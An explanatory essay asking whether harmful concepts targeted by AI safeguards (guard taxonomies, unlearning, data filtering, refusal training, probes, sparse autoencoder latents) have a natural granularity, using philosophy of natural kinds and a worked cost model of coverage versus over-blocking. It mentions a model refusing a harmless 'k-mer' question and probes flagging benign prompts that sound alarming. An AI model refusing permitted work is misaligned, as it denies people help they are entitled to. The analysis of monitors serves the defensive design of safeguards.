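# Whether the Harmful Concepts That AI Safety Measures Target Have a Natural Granularity

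## What granularity means for a policy, a model and a feature

In AI safety, granularity is how finely a safety measure divides harmful content. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop those models from helping people make weapons, commit fraud or abuse others. Every technique they use works on some unit, such as a category in a written policy, a set of documents the model should forget, or a pattern of numbers inside the network. Finer granularity means more units, each covering less. It is an open question whether harm has units of a natural size that a developer could discover, or only units that people choose.

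Suppose a student asks a chatbot how ricin, a poison from castor beans, stops a cell from making proteins. The question falls under biochemistry, toxicology, poisons and ricin itself, and a rule could target any of these levels. A rule against biochemistry would block the student's question, along with a patient's request for help reading a blood test. A rule against toxicology would allow the patient's request but still block questions from a pharmacologist who studies the side effects of drugs. A rule against poisons would allow the pharmacologist's questions but block one from a parent whose child has swallowed drain cleaner. A rule against ricin would allow the parent's question, but it would also allow the student's question if it were about abrin, a closely related poison from another plant. Each narrower rule reduces over-blocking (the blocking of harmless cases) but risks losing some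 coverage (the share of harmful cases that the measure catches).

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 542 biology prompts, records this nesting. It labels each prompt with a risk set, a theme and a type of agent, such as "toxin", plus the agent's name, such as ricin, if the prompt mentions one.

Developers face the same choice. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company narrowed the rule. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the new version still catches virology, toxicology and molecular design, but it diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in the company's tests. That figure does not isolate the effect of finer units, because Anthropic both wrote detailed exceptions for benign uses into the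 rules and reduced the safety margin, the band of very probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks out of caution. The line between harmful and benign work is still hard to draw in places. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

A system also may not act at the level of granularity at which its rules are written. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher recounts that Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, refused the question "what is a *k*-mer?" (a *k*-mer is a run of *k* letters in a genetic sequence) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses the same week.

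### The measures and their units

A guard model is a separate classifier that checks a user's prompt, or the main model's answer, against a safety policy. The policy usually contains a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with a definition for each. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model whose policy document has 46 parts, 29 on kinds of harm and 17 on harmless subjects. These divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories. Its makers used the subcategories to generate training examples, and paired each harmful one with a benign twin that shares its vocabulary. For example, the word "accelerant" appears in both arson and fire investigation. The finished guard uses only 75 labels, which it then reduces to a verdict of safe or unsafe. The guard therefore has no single granularity. The twins also address a problem that the ricin ladder leaves out. A topic label at any level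 covers both the student and the poisoner, so the guard has to distinguish them by intent.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The engineer supplies a forget set of text representing the knowledge to remove and a retain set representing the knowledge to keep. A widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that its internal response to the forget text moves towards a random vector while its response to the retain text stays the same. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) ran RMU as a comparison, with medical papers as the forget set and books from Project Gutenberg as the retain set. The unit removed is whatever the forget documents have in common, since no one writes down a category, and a retain set of old books contains little to show where medicine ends and biology begins.

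Data filtering acts earlier, using a classifier to remove text about the unwanted subject from the training data so that the model never learns it. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, and tried to keep biology intact. They defined the unit to filter through two separate choices, what counted as "medical" and how large a piece of text to remove.

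In trained refusal, the model itself learns to decline. The simplest method is to train it on examples that pair some questions with refusals and others with ordinary answers. A more elaborate method also shows the model the written policy. The template in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) supplies all the safety policies, directs the model to those for one named category, and has it reason about whether to refuse, comply or give a safe partial answer. This makes the policy's categories a direct part of the training, although the way the model generalises may not follow them.

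A trained refusal and a block by a guard classifier can look alike from outside. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) separates the two. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 46% of the hazardous prompts to refusing 74%, and over the same period its refusals changed from replies by the model to blocks by a classifier. A rise like that is not evidence of how the model itself divides up harm.

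### Features inside a model

The last measure is based on the model's activations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A direction is a line in the space of possible activations along which a concept varies.

Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented one with two can show the arithmetic. Let the activation for a token in the ricin question be x = (3, 1), and let the direction for "harmful request" be d = (0.6, 0.8). A linear probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the alarm threshold is 2, the probe flags the question. In steering, researchers add some amount of a direction to the activation to see how the model's behaviour changes. Adding 2d gives (4.2, 2.6), which raises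 the probe's score to 4.6, and the model continues computing as if the request had looked more harmful.

Probes began as a way to find out what information a network holds and where. They have since become misuse detectors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, because they reuse activations the model has already computed and so need little extra compute. *Undercurrent* (2026) trained very simple probes on 2,000 online comments, half of them labeled toxic by crowd vote, using the last token's activation in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The probes' AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen toxic comment scored above a randomly chosen harmless one 82% to 85% of the time. A probe's granularity comes from its labels, so sorting the comments into insults and threats gives a different direction from the toxicity direction found by sorting them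 into toxic and non-toxic.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b

Here the d's are the latents' directions, the f's measure how strongly each latent is active (most are zero), and b is a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f), the reconstruction error plus a penalty S, weighted by λ, that grows as more latents are active. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a latent and often interpret that latent as one concept.

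In the invented example, suppose the dictionary has a "toxin" latent at (1, 0) and a "laboratory" latent at (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) is then three times the toxin latent plus the laboratory latent, so two latents are active. A larger dictionary can include a "toxin in a laboratory" latent that points along (3, 1) and reconstructs the activation exactly on its own. If S counts active latents, the penalty falls from 2λ to λ, so training favours the compound concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary learns six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one may learn nine, including "blue square". The paper also breaks down a real latent for "Einstein" into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

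Latents inside the model therefore vary in granularity, like the steps of the ricin ladder. Rathi and Radford searched an SAE for medical latents, kept 600, and noted that they ranged from references to health in general to research data on a single drug, Galafold.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Authors in this field use "fine-grained" in three senses. In the first, it means that the concepts are narrower. *CHILLGuard* (2026) presents a taxonomy for Chinese-language models that is fine-grained in this sense, with 5 broad categories and 31 narrow ones.

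The second is smaller pieces of text. A measure can judge a document, a sentence or a single token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores every token, and its base version flags an answer if any token reaches 0.91 or three in a row reach 0.86. Small pieces still depend on context, since the token "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Training labels also often cover more text than each verdict does. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) trains its probe on one label per exchange but needs a reading at every token, so it smooths the readings over a sliding window.

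In the third meaning, finer granularity means more degrees of severity. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) puts a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe and calls the result fine-grained. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a rival system with a continuous sensitivity setting from 0 to 1, calls the strict and loose modes built on those three levels coarse-grained. To identify controversial items, the Qwen Team trained pairs of classifiers on mixes with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and chose the items on which the two disagreed. Other proportions would presumably have changed which items were labeled controversial.

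A system can be fine in one sense and coarse in another.

| Work | Concepts | Piece of text | Degrees of severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 2,940 subcategories in training, 75 labels in use | Whole prompt | Two |
| The Qwen Team | Nine categories | Whole text, or each token as the model writes it | Three |
| Rathi and Radford | One: medicine | Document or token | None: keep or remove |
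| Marshall and colleagues | Themes and categories within biology | Whole prompt | Three risk sets |

The question of a natural grain is mainly about the first column. The other two matter because a gain from using smaller pieces of text, or from adding a severity level, is easy to mistake for a gain from narrower concepts. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) separates topic from severity, with 15 harm categories (divided into 55 subcategories) and five severity levels. The risk sets of Marshall and colleagues combine the two, since each set is both a level of danger and a list of topics.

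### What would count as a natural grain

A grain is natural to the extent that it passes three checks. Running them doesn't require first settling whether harms are natural kinds in the philosopher's sense.

It is difficult to tell whether independent makers reach the same divisions, because taxonomies borrow heavily from one another. The categories of *SafeAtlas-VL* descend from a list that had already merged academic taxonomies with the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, so its agreement with those sources is not independent. Makers who start from different sources can reach different categories. *CHILLGuard*, for example, works from Chinese regulation, and its first category is violations of core socialist values. The right divisions also depend on purpose. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) rejects a division of hate speech into nine kinds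 as too fine for a medical chatbot, which only has to block all of them.

Attempts to merge categories are more telling when some categories don't combine well. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) condenses the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a public safety standard, into seven categories. It leaves non-violent crime, specialised advice and self-harm unmerged on the grounds that their signals do not combine cleanly with any others, even though public data on self-harm are scarce and a merger would have helped.

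The second check is whether the divisions stay the same when the dictionary size, the model or the random start changes. Leask and colleagues set a demanding version of this standard for SAEs. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They found that the latents change with the size of the dictionary.

Stability alone, however, is little proof that a probe has isolated harmfulness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests stayed about as accurate on later versions of a model, although the direction had rotated by as much as 35 degrees. But on an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming vocabulary.

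The third check is to intervene on part of a category. If the category is a real unit inside the model, unlearning or steering on some of its members should also change the model's behavior on the members left out, but not on anything outside the category. The second condition is needed because an intervention that makes a model refuse everything also affects all the members together. The test also needs cleanly separated groups, which *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) provides. It compares steering with ordinary fine-tuning on harm in general and on three narrower scopes (cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity), and assigns every test prompt to exactly one of the three. But the researchers chose those scopes themselves, and "physical harm" combines violence with human trafficking and animal abuse. Successful steering on that scope would show that the grouping is usable, but not whether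 it is one unit or several. Testing that would require steering on violence alone and checking whether the model's answers about trafficking changed.

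## Arguments for and against natural divisions among harmful concepts

Philosophers call a group a natural kind, with gold as the usual example, if its members belong together because of how the world is and not only because people find the grouping convenient. If harm had natural kinds, that would explain why developers working independently might arrive at the same categories, and why an intervention on part of a category might carry over to the rest. Whether harm has natural kinds depends on what makes two things similar, which is hard to define.

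### Why counting shared properties fails

The obvious proposal is that requests belong together when they have many properties in common. In 1969 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that a plain count of properties can never separate one pair from another. Three requests to a chatbot are enough to show why:

- A student asks how ricin stops a cell from making proteins.
- A poisoner asks how much ricin to put in someone's food.
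- A forger asks how to fake a doctor's signature.

A predicate is anything that is either true or false of a request. Two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same requests. With three requests, a predicate can be true or false of each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 predicates in all.

| True of | Example |
|---|---|
| None | "is in Latin" |
| Student only | "asks about cells" |
| Poisoner only | "mentions food" |
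| Forger only | "mentions a signature" |
| Student and poisoner | "mentions ricin" |
| Poisoner and forger | "would help a crime" |
| Student and forger | "does not mention food" |
| All three | "is a question" |

Two requests share a predicate when it is true of both. With three requests, the predicate can be either true or false of the third, so every pair shares exactly two predicates. With n requests there are 2ⁿ predicates, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. By this count, the student's question and the poisoner's are equally similar to the forger's. Watanabe called the result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it makes a duckling and a swan as alike as two swans. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) later treated it as one of a family of puzzles that arise from logic and language.

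Most people will object that "does not mention food" is not a real point of resemblance. Some philosophers agree, and hold that only a sparse set of predicates stands for genuine properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, argues that the obvious ways of shortening the list of predicates don't help. Every pair of requests has two predicates in common if we drop those that are true of nothing, and none if we keep only the most specific ones, each true of a single request.

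David Armstrong's theory lies between these extremes. It accepts "and" properties that something actually has, but no "or" properties. If "mentions ricin" and "would help a crime" are both genuine properties, then so is "mentions ricin and would help a crime", because the poisoner's request has both. But "mentions ricin" is logically equivalent to "mentions ricin, or mentions ricin and would help a crime", and the theory excludes an "or" of two different properties. The theory can avoid this contradiction only if the properties are identical. Each request would then have a single property and share none with any other.

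Blumson keeps all the predicates but gives them different weights. The similarity of two requests is the total weight of the predicates they share divided by the total weight of the predicates that apply to either. Suppose "would help a crime" weighs 3, "mentions ricin" weighs 1, and the rest weigh nothing. Both weighted predicates apply to the poisoner's request, only the first to the forger's, and only the second to the student's. The poisoner and the forger then score 3/4, and the student and the poisoner score 1/4. Swapping the two weights swaps the scores, so a filter that had grouped requests by criminal purpose would group them by whether they mention ricin.

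The theorem is therefore compatible with natural divisions, provided that something in the world sets the weights. Philosophers disagree about whether anything does. Nelson Goodman took the weights to reflect what matters to people, while David Lewis took some properties to be objectively more natural than others. Blumson does not decide between them, but proposes that a narrower predicate must weigh at least as much as any broader one that it implies. For example, "mentions ricin" cannot weigh less than "mentions a poison". This rule applies at every level from biochemistry down to ricin, so it gives no reason to stop at any particular level.

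### Several classifications, each for a purpose

John Dupré, a philosopher of biology, holds that the weight given to each property depends on the purpose of the classification, and that there are many purposes. In *Disorder*, Dupré (2025) gives the example of cedar. Carpenters use the name for rot-resistant wood from true cedars, junipers and cypresses, which botanists put in different groups. Both groupings pick out real properties and support good predictions, so neither is a mistake. Biologists themselves use more than two dozen definitions of a species, some based on ancestry and others on ecology or genetics. Dupré calls his view that kinds are real but form many overlapping sets "promiscuous realism".

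Dupré illustrates the problem of granularity with a program called *structure*, which geneticists have used to sort people by ancestry. Researchers choose the number of groups, and the program returns the best grouping of that size. With five groups, the divisions roughly match the continents. With six, the extra group is the Kalash, a people of about 4,000 in northwest Pakistan. The genetic patterns are real at both settings, but nothing in the output makes five the right number.

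Categories can also have values built into them. Dupré points out that measuring inflation requires deciding whose purchases count. If yachts get cheaper while food gets more expensive, a national average understates the inflation poor households face. Anyone who ranks harms by severity must similarly decide whose losses count.

Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, makes two main objections to Dupré's view. The first is that everyday language isn't meant to pick out natural kinds, so differences between everyday and scientific categories prove little. The second is that the rival definitions of a species may be incomplete parts of one account that biologists have yet to put together, or may suit different organisms, with one definition for plants and microbes and another for animals. Dupré (1996), in a reply also titled *Promiscuous Realism*, concedes that biologists could still converge.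 But he argues that evolution is a diverse set of processes, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a single set of categories, and that ecologists have to study plants, microbes and animals together.

Wilson's point about everyday language also applies well to safety policies. A bank and a hospital can write different lists of harms because they face different risks, so the difference is poor evidence about whether natural divisions exist. Dupré's reply applies only if harms are as varied in origin as species are. That seems likely, since poison injures people through chemistry, fraud through false belief and harassment through fear.

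### Kinds that share a cause

Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that a natural kind can be a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. He calls these homeostatic property clusters. No single property has to be present in every member. In a species, for example, interbreeding spreads genes through the population and so keeps body form, physiology and behaviour correlated. The boundaries between species are blurred because new species arise through intermediate populations, and a definition that sharpened them would misdescribe evolution. The many borderline cases in any harm policy therefore don't prove that its categories are artificial.

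Any two of the three requests have something in common, but all three share nothing except being questions. Goodman called such a group an imperfect community. According to Hacking (1991), Boyd's theory of clusters avoids this problem because a shared mechanism can unite members even when no shared property does.

Boyd places kinds on a scale by how much people need to rely on them to explain things. The definition of a gene has to follow the causal facts closely, while that of a fish fork is largely arbitrary. Legal marriage in New York State is mixed because it involves both consent, which psychologists can study, and the proper ordination of the clergy, which is mostly convention.

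Boyd's paper answers Ian Hacking's objection that people, not nature, decide which resemblances make a family. Classifying people also changes how they behave, so the divisions a theory is meant to find may move once someone names them. In online scams, for example, urgency, impersonation and demands for unusual payment occur together because the scammer needs the money before the victim checks the story. This need is a common cause in Boyd's sense, but scammers change their wording once a filter blocks urgent language. Boyd replies that classification affects the world only through ordinary causes, which investigators can study like any others. Scams therefore still count as a kind, because the scammer's motive still produces the cluster of features, but the filter's makers have to keep revising its list of signs.

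Carl Craver's objection is more troublesome for granularity. To say that one mechanism holds a cluster together, somebody has to decide where that mechanism stops and how alike two mechanisms must be to count as the same. If those decisions depend on human interests, so does the size of the kind. *In Response to Craver* (2016), a blog essay that defends a version of Boyd's theory, accepts that it must answer this objection or leave the theory as a refined form of convention. Boyd's own position partly agrees with Craver's, because he took the boundaries of kinds to come from human interests and the facts of nature together, as Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) explain.

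### The level that predicts most

Psychologists have used experiments to look for the best level of a hierarchy. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) reports asking people to list the attributes of things at three levels. People listed few for "furniture", many for "chair" and hardly any more for "kitchen chair". The paper calls the middle level "basic". It is the broadest level at which members still have much in common.

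Mark Gluck and James Corter turned this idea into a measure, category utility, in 1985. In the form that researchers use to compare whole sets of categories, it is:

CU = (1/K) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [ Σ P(f | Cₖ)² − Σ P(f)² ]

K is the number of categories, P(Cₖ) is the share of cases in category k, and the sums in the brackets run over every possible value f of every feature. Each sum of squares is the expected number of features a person would guess correctly by guessing each value as often as it occurs. A yes/no feature that splits the cases evenly adds ½ to the sum, and one that never varies adds 1. Category utility is therefore the expected increase in correct guesses from knowing the category, divided by the number of categories.

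In an invented set of eight harmful requests, four are about poisoning and four about fraud. All the poisoning requests name a chemical, all the fraud requests ask for a false document, and half of each group name a victim. Without categories, a person guesses 3 × ½ = 1.5 features correctly on average. Knowing the topic raises this to 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5. Dividing the gain by the number of categories gives the two topics a utility of (2.5 − 1.5)/2 = 0.5. Splitting each topic again by whether the request names a victim makes all three features certain, but with four categories the utility falls to (3 − 1.5)/4 = 0.375, so the middle level, division by topic, has the highest utility.

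A hypothetical second description of the same requests adds two features, a grudge and the victim's daily routine, which both appear in exactly the requests that name a victim.

| Division | Categories | Utility, three features | Utility, five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests together | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| By topic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By whether a victim is named | 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| By both | 4 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

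With the longer list, the best division cuts across topics. Only the description of the requests has changed, so the choice of features provides the weighting required by the ugly duckling theorem. The result also depends on the factor 1/K. Without it, a finer division could never score worse than a coarser one, and the best level would always be one category for each distinct kind of request.

Experiments on experts raise the same doubt. Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, found that dog and bird experts used specific names such as "beagle" as readily as "dog" within their own field. Rosch's group had allowed for this, arguing that correlations between attributes exist in the world but people notice only as many as their knowledge permits. A toxicologist and a content moderator could therefore disagree about the basic level of poisons and both be right.

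### When two observers must share a concept

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, most details of a thing do not matter at a distance, and the little that still matters forms a compact summary. Very different minds should learn the same summaries, because they need them for prediction. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this must happen. A latent here is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain its observations, not an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

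Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses latents that fully explain how the parts are related. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are zero, or nearly so.

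H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit.

If Λ is natural, any latent Bob chooses determines it. Bob's latent explains the whole relationship between X₁ and X₂, so it must capture everything they have in common, including Λ, which can be read from either part. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either one trivially explains the relationship. Alice can therefore be sure that Bob's latent determines hers only if hers can be read from each part alone.

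Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. It can be measured from any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium, and once it is known, distant chunks provide almost no further information about one another. The example also shows how the theorem determines granularity. "Hot or cold" is too coarse, because the temperatures of two chunks would still be correlated within "hot". Adding the position of one molecule to the temperature makes the description too fine, because that position can't be inferred from a distant chunk. Any two natural latents for the same pair of parts carry the same information, so only one granularity is right for that pair.

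However, many pairs of parts have no exact natural latent, because one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either part with the same result and fixing that quantity makes the parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that approximate versions are enough. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and notes which side came up more often in each batch of 1,000. One batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, so the theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

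Alice and Bob must also agree beforehand on how to divide the world into parts. Wentworth and Lorell require only one division that both accept, which is a weaker condition than a shared list of features. But the latent can still depend on which division Alice and Bob choose.

### Whether "harmful" meets the conditions

A student and a poisoner can ask about the same topic. The text reliably shows that topic, but harm also depends on intent, on who receives the answer and on what happens next, which the text may not show. For example, a phishing email does no damage when a company uses it in a training drill.

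This is a problem for redundancy. Let X₁ be the text of a request and X₂ what the asker does with the answer, and suppose that everyone who asks about ricin uses the student's exact words. If one asker in a hundred is a poisoner, the uncertainty about intent is 0.081 bits both before and after reading the text. This error is small compared with the one in the coin example, but it equals the entire initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For rare harms, the size of an error is meaningful only relative to the total uncertainty.

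A text's topic is a better candidate for a natural latent than harmful intent is. Almost any paragraph of an article on ricin reveals that the subject is ricin, so two readers of the article should end up with that concept. Harmful intent could also qualify if an observer saw more of a user's conversations. A plan to poison someone might be evident in each of several months of conversations. Whether harm is a natural latent therefore depends partly on whether a safety measure reads one prompt or a whole history.

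The broad category "harmful" also fits Boyd's theory of natural kinds poorly, because no single mechanism connects poisoning with fraud and harassment. Narrower categories vary in how well they fit, as examples from chemistry and law show.

Nerve agents such as sarin block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that switches off the signals from nerves to muscles. That mechanism explains why their symptoms occur together and why the same antidotes work against several of them. But some insecticides and the Alzheimer's drug donepezil also block the enzyme, so the natural kind includes more than weapons. A treaty or policy has to separate the weapons from the other chemicals using facts such as potency and purpose.

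Unlicensed financial advice is closer to the marriage example. Economists can study the causes and effects of bad advice, but licensing is a matter of law, and the same sentence can be legal from one speaker and illegal from another.

| Theory | Nerve agents | Unlicensed financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ugly duckling theorem | No group without weights, which chemistry could supply | No group without weights, which the law supplies |
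| Promiscuous realism | Real, but doctors and arms inspectors may group them differently | Real for a regulator, with limits that vary by country |
| Property clusters | Natural, but the cluster includes some insecticides and medicines | Mixed: the losses have causes, the licence is convention |
| Basic level | Probably "poison" for most people, "nerve agent" for a chemist | Probably "financial advice", since "unlicensed" adds one feature |
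| Natural latents | Shared, because many separate observations reveal the mechanism | Not shared, unless both observers can see who holds a licence |

The theories that favour natural divisions imply different results when someone intervenes on a model. If a model has learned the chemistry, training it to refuse questions about sarin should affect its answers about other nerve agents, and perhaps about insecticides. Training it to refuse to give unlicensed financial advice should also affect the lawful advice it gives, because the two can be worded identically.

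## How dividing a category changes coverage and over-blocking

A developer has to set category boundaries whether or not harm has natural divisions. If a safety measure makes one decision per category, such as a guard model that blocks everything it classifies as "toxicology", the developer can calculate when dividing a category further is worthwhile.

### The blocking rule

Let a category contain h harmful requests and n harmless ones. Wrongly blocking a harmless request costs 1, and missing a harmful request costs r. Blocking the whole category then costs n and allowing it costs rh, so the developer should block it when

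rh > n

and the cost of the category is the smaller of the two numbers, min(n, rh). Put as a proportion, the developer should block when the harmful share of the category is above 1/(1 + r). If r is 20, the threshold is 1 in 21, which means blocking a category even if 95% of the requests in it are harmless. This is a case of a general principle in Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*: choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting on something that is probably false. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment although the payment is most likely legitimate.

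The value of r is a judgement about how bad the harm is. A missed request for a nerve agent is far worse than a missed request for an insult, so a real policy would need a different r for each kind of harm.

Now suppose the developer splits the category into two parts and labels every request correctly. The total cost cannot rise:

min(n₁, rh₁) + min(n₂, rh₂) ≤ min(n₁ + n₂, rh₁ + rh₂)

After dividing a category, the developer can always treat both parts as they treated the whole, with the same expected loss, and has a reason to treat one part differently only if that lowers the loss. Elkan makes the same point about decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. The expected loss at a branching point is never lower than the combined expected loss of its branches, and the two are equal only if the best decision is the same on every branch. Dividing a category therefore does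 not reduce the expected loss if both parts get the same decision.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 biology requests, which fall into four subcategories.

| Subcategory | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share | Block if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: coursework | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | Never |
| B: laboratory methods | 2,970 | 30 | 1% | 99 |
| C: toxins | 810 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
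| D: producing toxins | 20 | 80 | 80% | 0.25 |
| All biology | 9,800 | 200 | 2% | 49 |

At r = 20, a developer with a single biology category should allow all of it, because missing 200 harmful requests gives a loss of 20 × 200 = 4,000, compared with 9,800 for blocking everything. With four subcategories, the developer blocks C and D, for a loss of 810 + 20 from the harmless requests in them, and allows B, for a loss of 20 × 30 = 600. The total loss is 1,430.

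At r = 100, the developer's best option with the undivided category is to block all of it, for a loss of 9,800. With the subcategories, the developer blocks B, C and D, and the loss falls to 2,970 + 810 + 20 = 3,800.

| r | Undivided: decision and cost | Divided: blocked | Divided: cost | Harm caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Allow, 4,000 | C, D | 1,430 | 85% | 8.5% |
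| 60 | Block, 9,800 | C, D | 2,630 | 85% | 8.5% |
| 100 | Block, 9,800 | B, C, D | 3,800 | 100% | 39% |

Dividing the category lowers the loss in every row, but the effects on coverage and over-blocking vary. At r = 20, division raises coverage from 0% to 85% but introduces some over-blocking. At r = 100, it leaves coverage at 100% and cuts over-blocking from 100% to 39%. At r = 60, coverage falls from 100% to 85% because the developer can now choose to let B through. Finer categories therefore don't always catch more harm, even with perfect labels.

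Two categories would be enough at any one value of r. At r = 20, the only boundary that matters is between B and C, so the developer could merge A with B and C with D without increasing the total loss. At r = 100, the boundary that matters is between A and B. Using that boundary at r = 20 would reduce the loss only from 4,000 to 3,800. The best division depends on r and on who uses the product as much as on the biology. If the chatbot became popular with toxicologists and the harmless requests in C tripled to 2,430, the developer should allow C at r = 20.

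A filter's behaviour can also change a lot when the total penalty for its errors barely changes. At r = 100, blocking B adds 2,970 to the total and allowing it adds 3,000, but blocking B raises the share of harmless requests blocked from 8.5% to 39%.

### Mislabelled requests and small samples

Suppose that at r = 20 the classifier mislabels 300 of A's requests as C. The developer still blocks C, but the cost rises from 1,430 to 1,730 and over-blocking rises from 8.5% to 11.5%. The mislabelled requests are only 5% of A, but A is so large that they increase the number of harmless requests labelled C by more than a third. If more than 990 of A's requests are mislabelled as C, blocking C costs more than allowing it. The developer then allows C and catches only the 80 harmful requests in D, or 40% of all harmful requests.

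Even so, the cost with the category divided is still below 4,000. As long as the developer knows how many harmful and harmless requests carry each label, bad labels can only shrink the saving. If the classifier assigned labels at random, about 2% of the requests under each label would be harmful, the developer would allow them all, and the saving would disappear. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, a survey of the economics of legal rules, Kaplow (1997) similarly notes that if courts assign acts to categories largely at random, the effect is much as if the law had never distinguished them.

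In practice the developer has to estimate the counts from a sample, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the developer checks 3% of the requests by hand, the sample includes 27 from C. At r = 20, the developer will block C if at least two of the 27 are harmful. The developer has about a 23% chance of finding fewer than two and wrongly allowing C, so the expected loss from C is about 1,040 instead of 810.

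If the developer splits C into nine topics of 100 requests, each with 10 harmful ones, it has three checked requests per topic. Each topic has a 73% chance that all three are harmless, in which case the developer allows the topic. The expected loss from C rises to about 1,530, even though every label is correct.

Elkan recommends smoothing estimates from small samples. Laplace smoothing, for example, adds one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary harmless case to every sample. A topic with three harmless requests then has an estimated harmful share of 1 in 5, above the threshold of 1 in 21. The developer would block every topic with fewer than 19 checked requests, even if all of them were harmless. This smoothing protects against missed harm, but a developer who keeps splitting categories will block many harmless requests because their topics have too little data.

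### Disagreement among labellers

People also disagree about which requests are harmful. Annotators for *Paved with True Intents* (2026) relabelled prompts from an existing safety dataset, and 27.5% of the prompts switched between safe and harmful. The researchers had picked borderline prompts that a strong guard model misclassified, so the figure would be lower for ordinary traffic. But even a small disagreement can reverse the decision for a category close to its threshold. At r = 100, if a second labeller decides that one of the 30 harmful requests in B is harmless, the loss is 2,900 from allowing B and 2,971 from blocking it, so the developer should then allow all 3,000 requests.

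It is less clear whether finer categories make labellers disagree more. *What determines inter-coder agreement in manual annotations* (Bayerl and Paul, 2011), a meta-analysis, lists the number of categories among seven factors that influence agreement. But broad categories can also cause disagreement. For *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), human annotators at Cisco labelled 392 test conversations. The three annotators were not unanimous about harmful intent in 30.1% of conversations for "non-violent crime", which ranges from copyright infringement to making drugs, but in only 2.3% for "hate speech". The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of breadth, because the test set has no hate speech category and therefore contains few hard cases of hate speech.

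Splitting non-violent crime into narrower categories would settle some of those arguments, but it would also create more similar categories for annotators to confuse. Berlin and Swanda found that annotators often put a conversation under a sibling category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. One way to avoid this is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each category. Annotators for *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety test, answered a question of this kind when they judged whether a proposed category fitted a prompt. Two annotators agreed 94.2% of the time on that question and 94.4% of the time on whether a prompt was harmful. However, accepting or rejecting a suggestion is easier than choosing from a long list, and the 94.2% figure covers only prompts that both annotators had already judged harmful.

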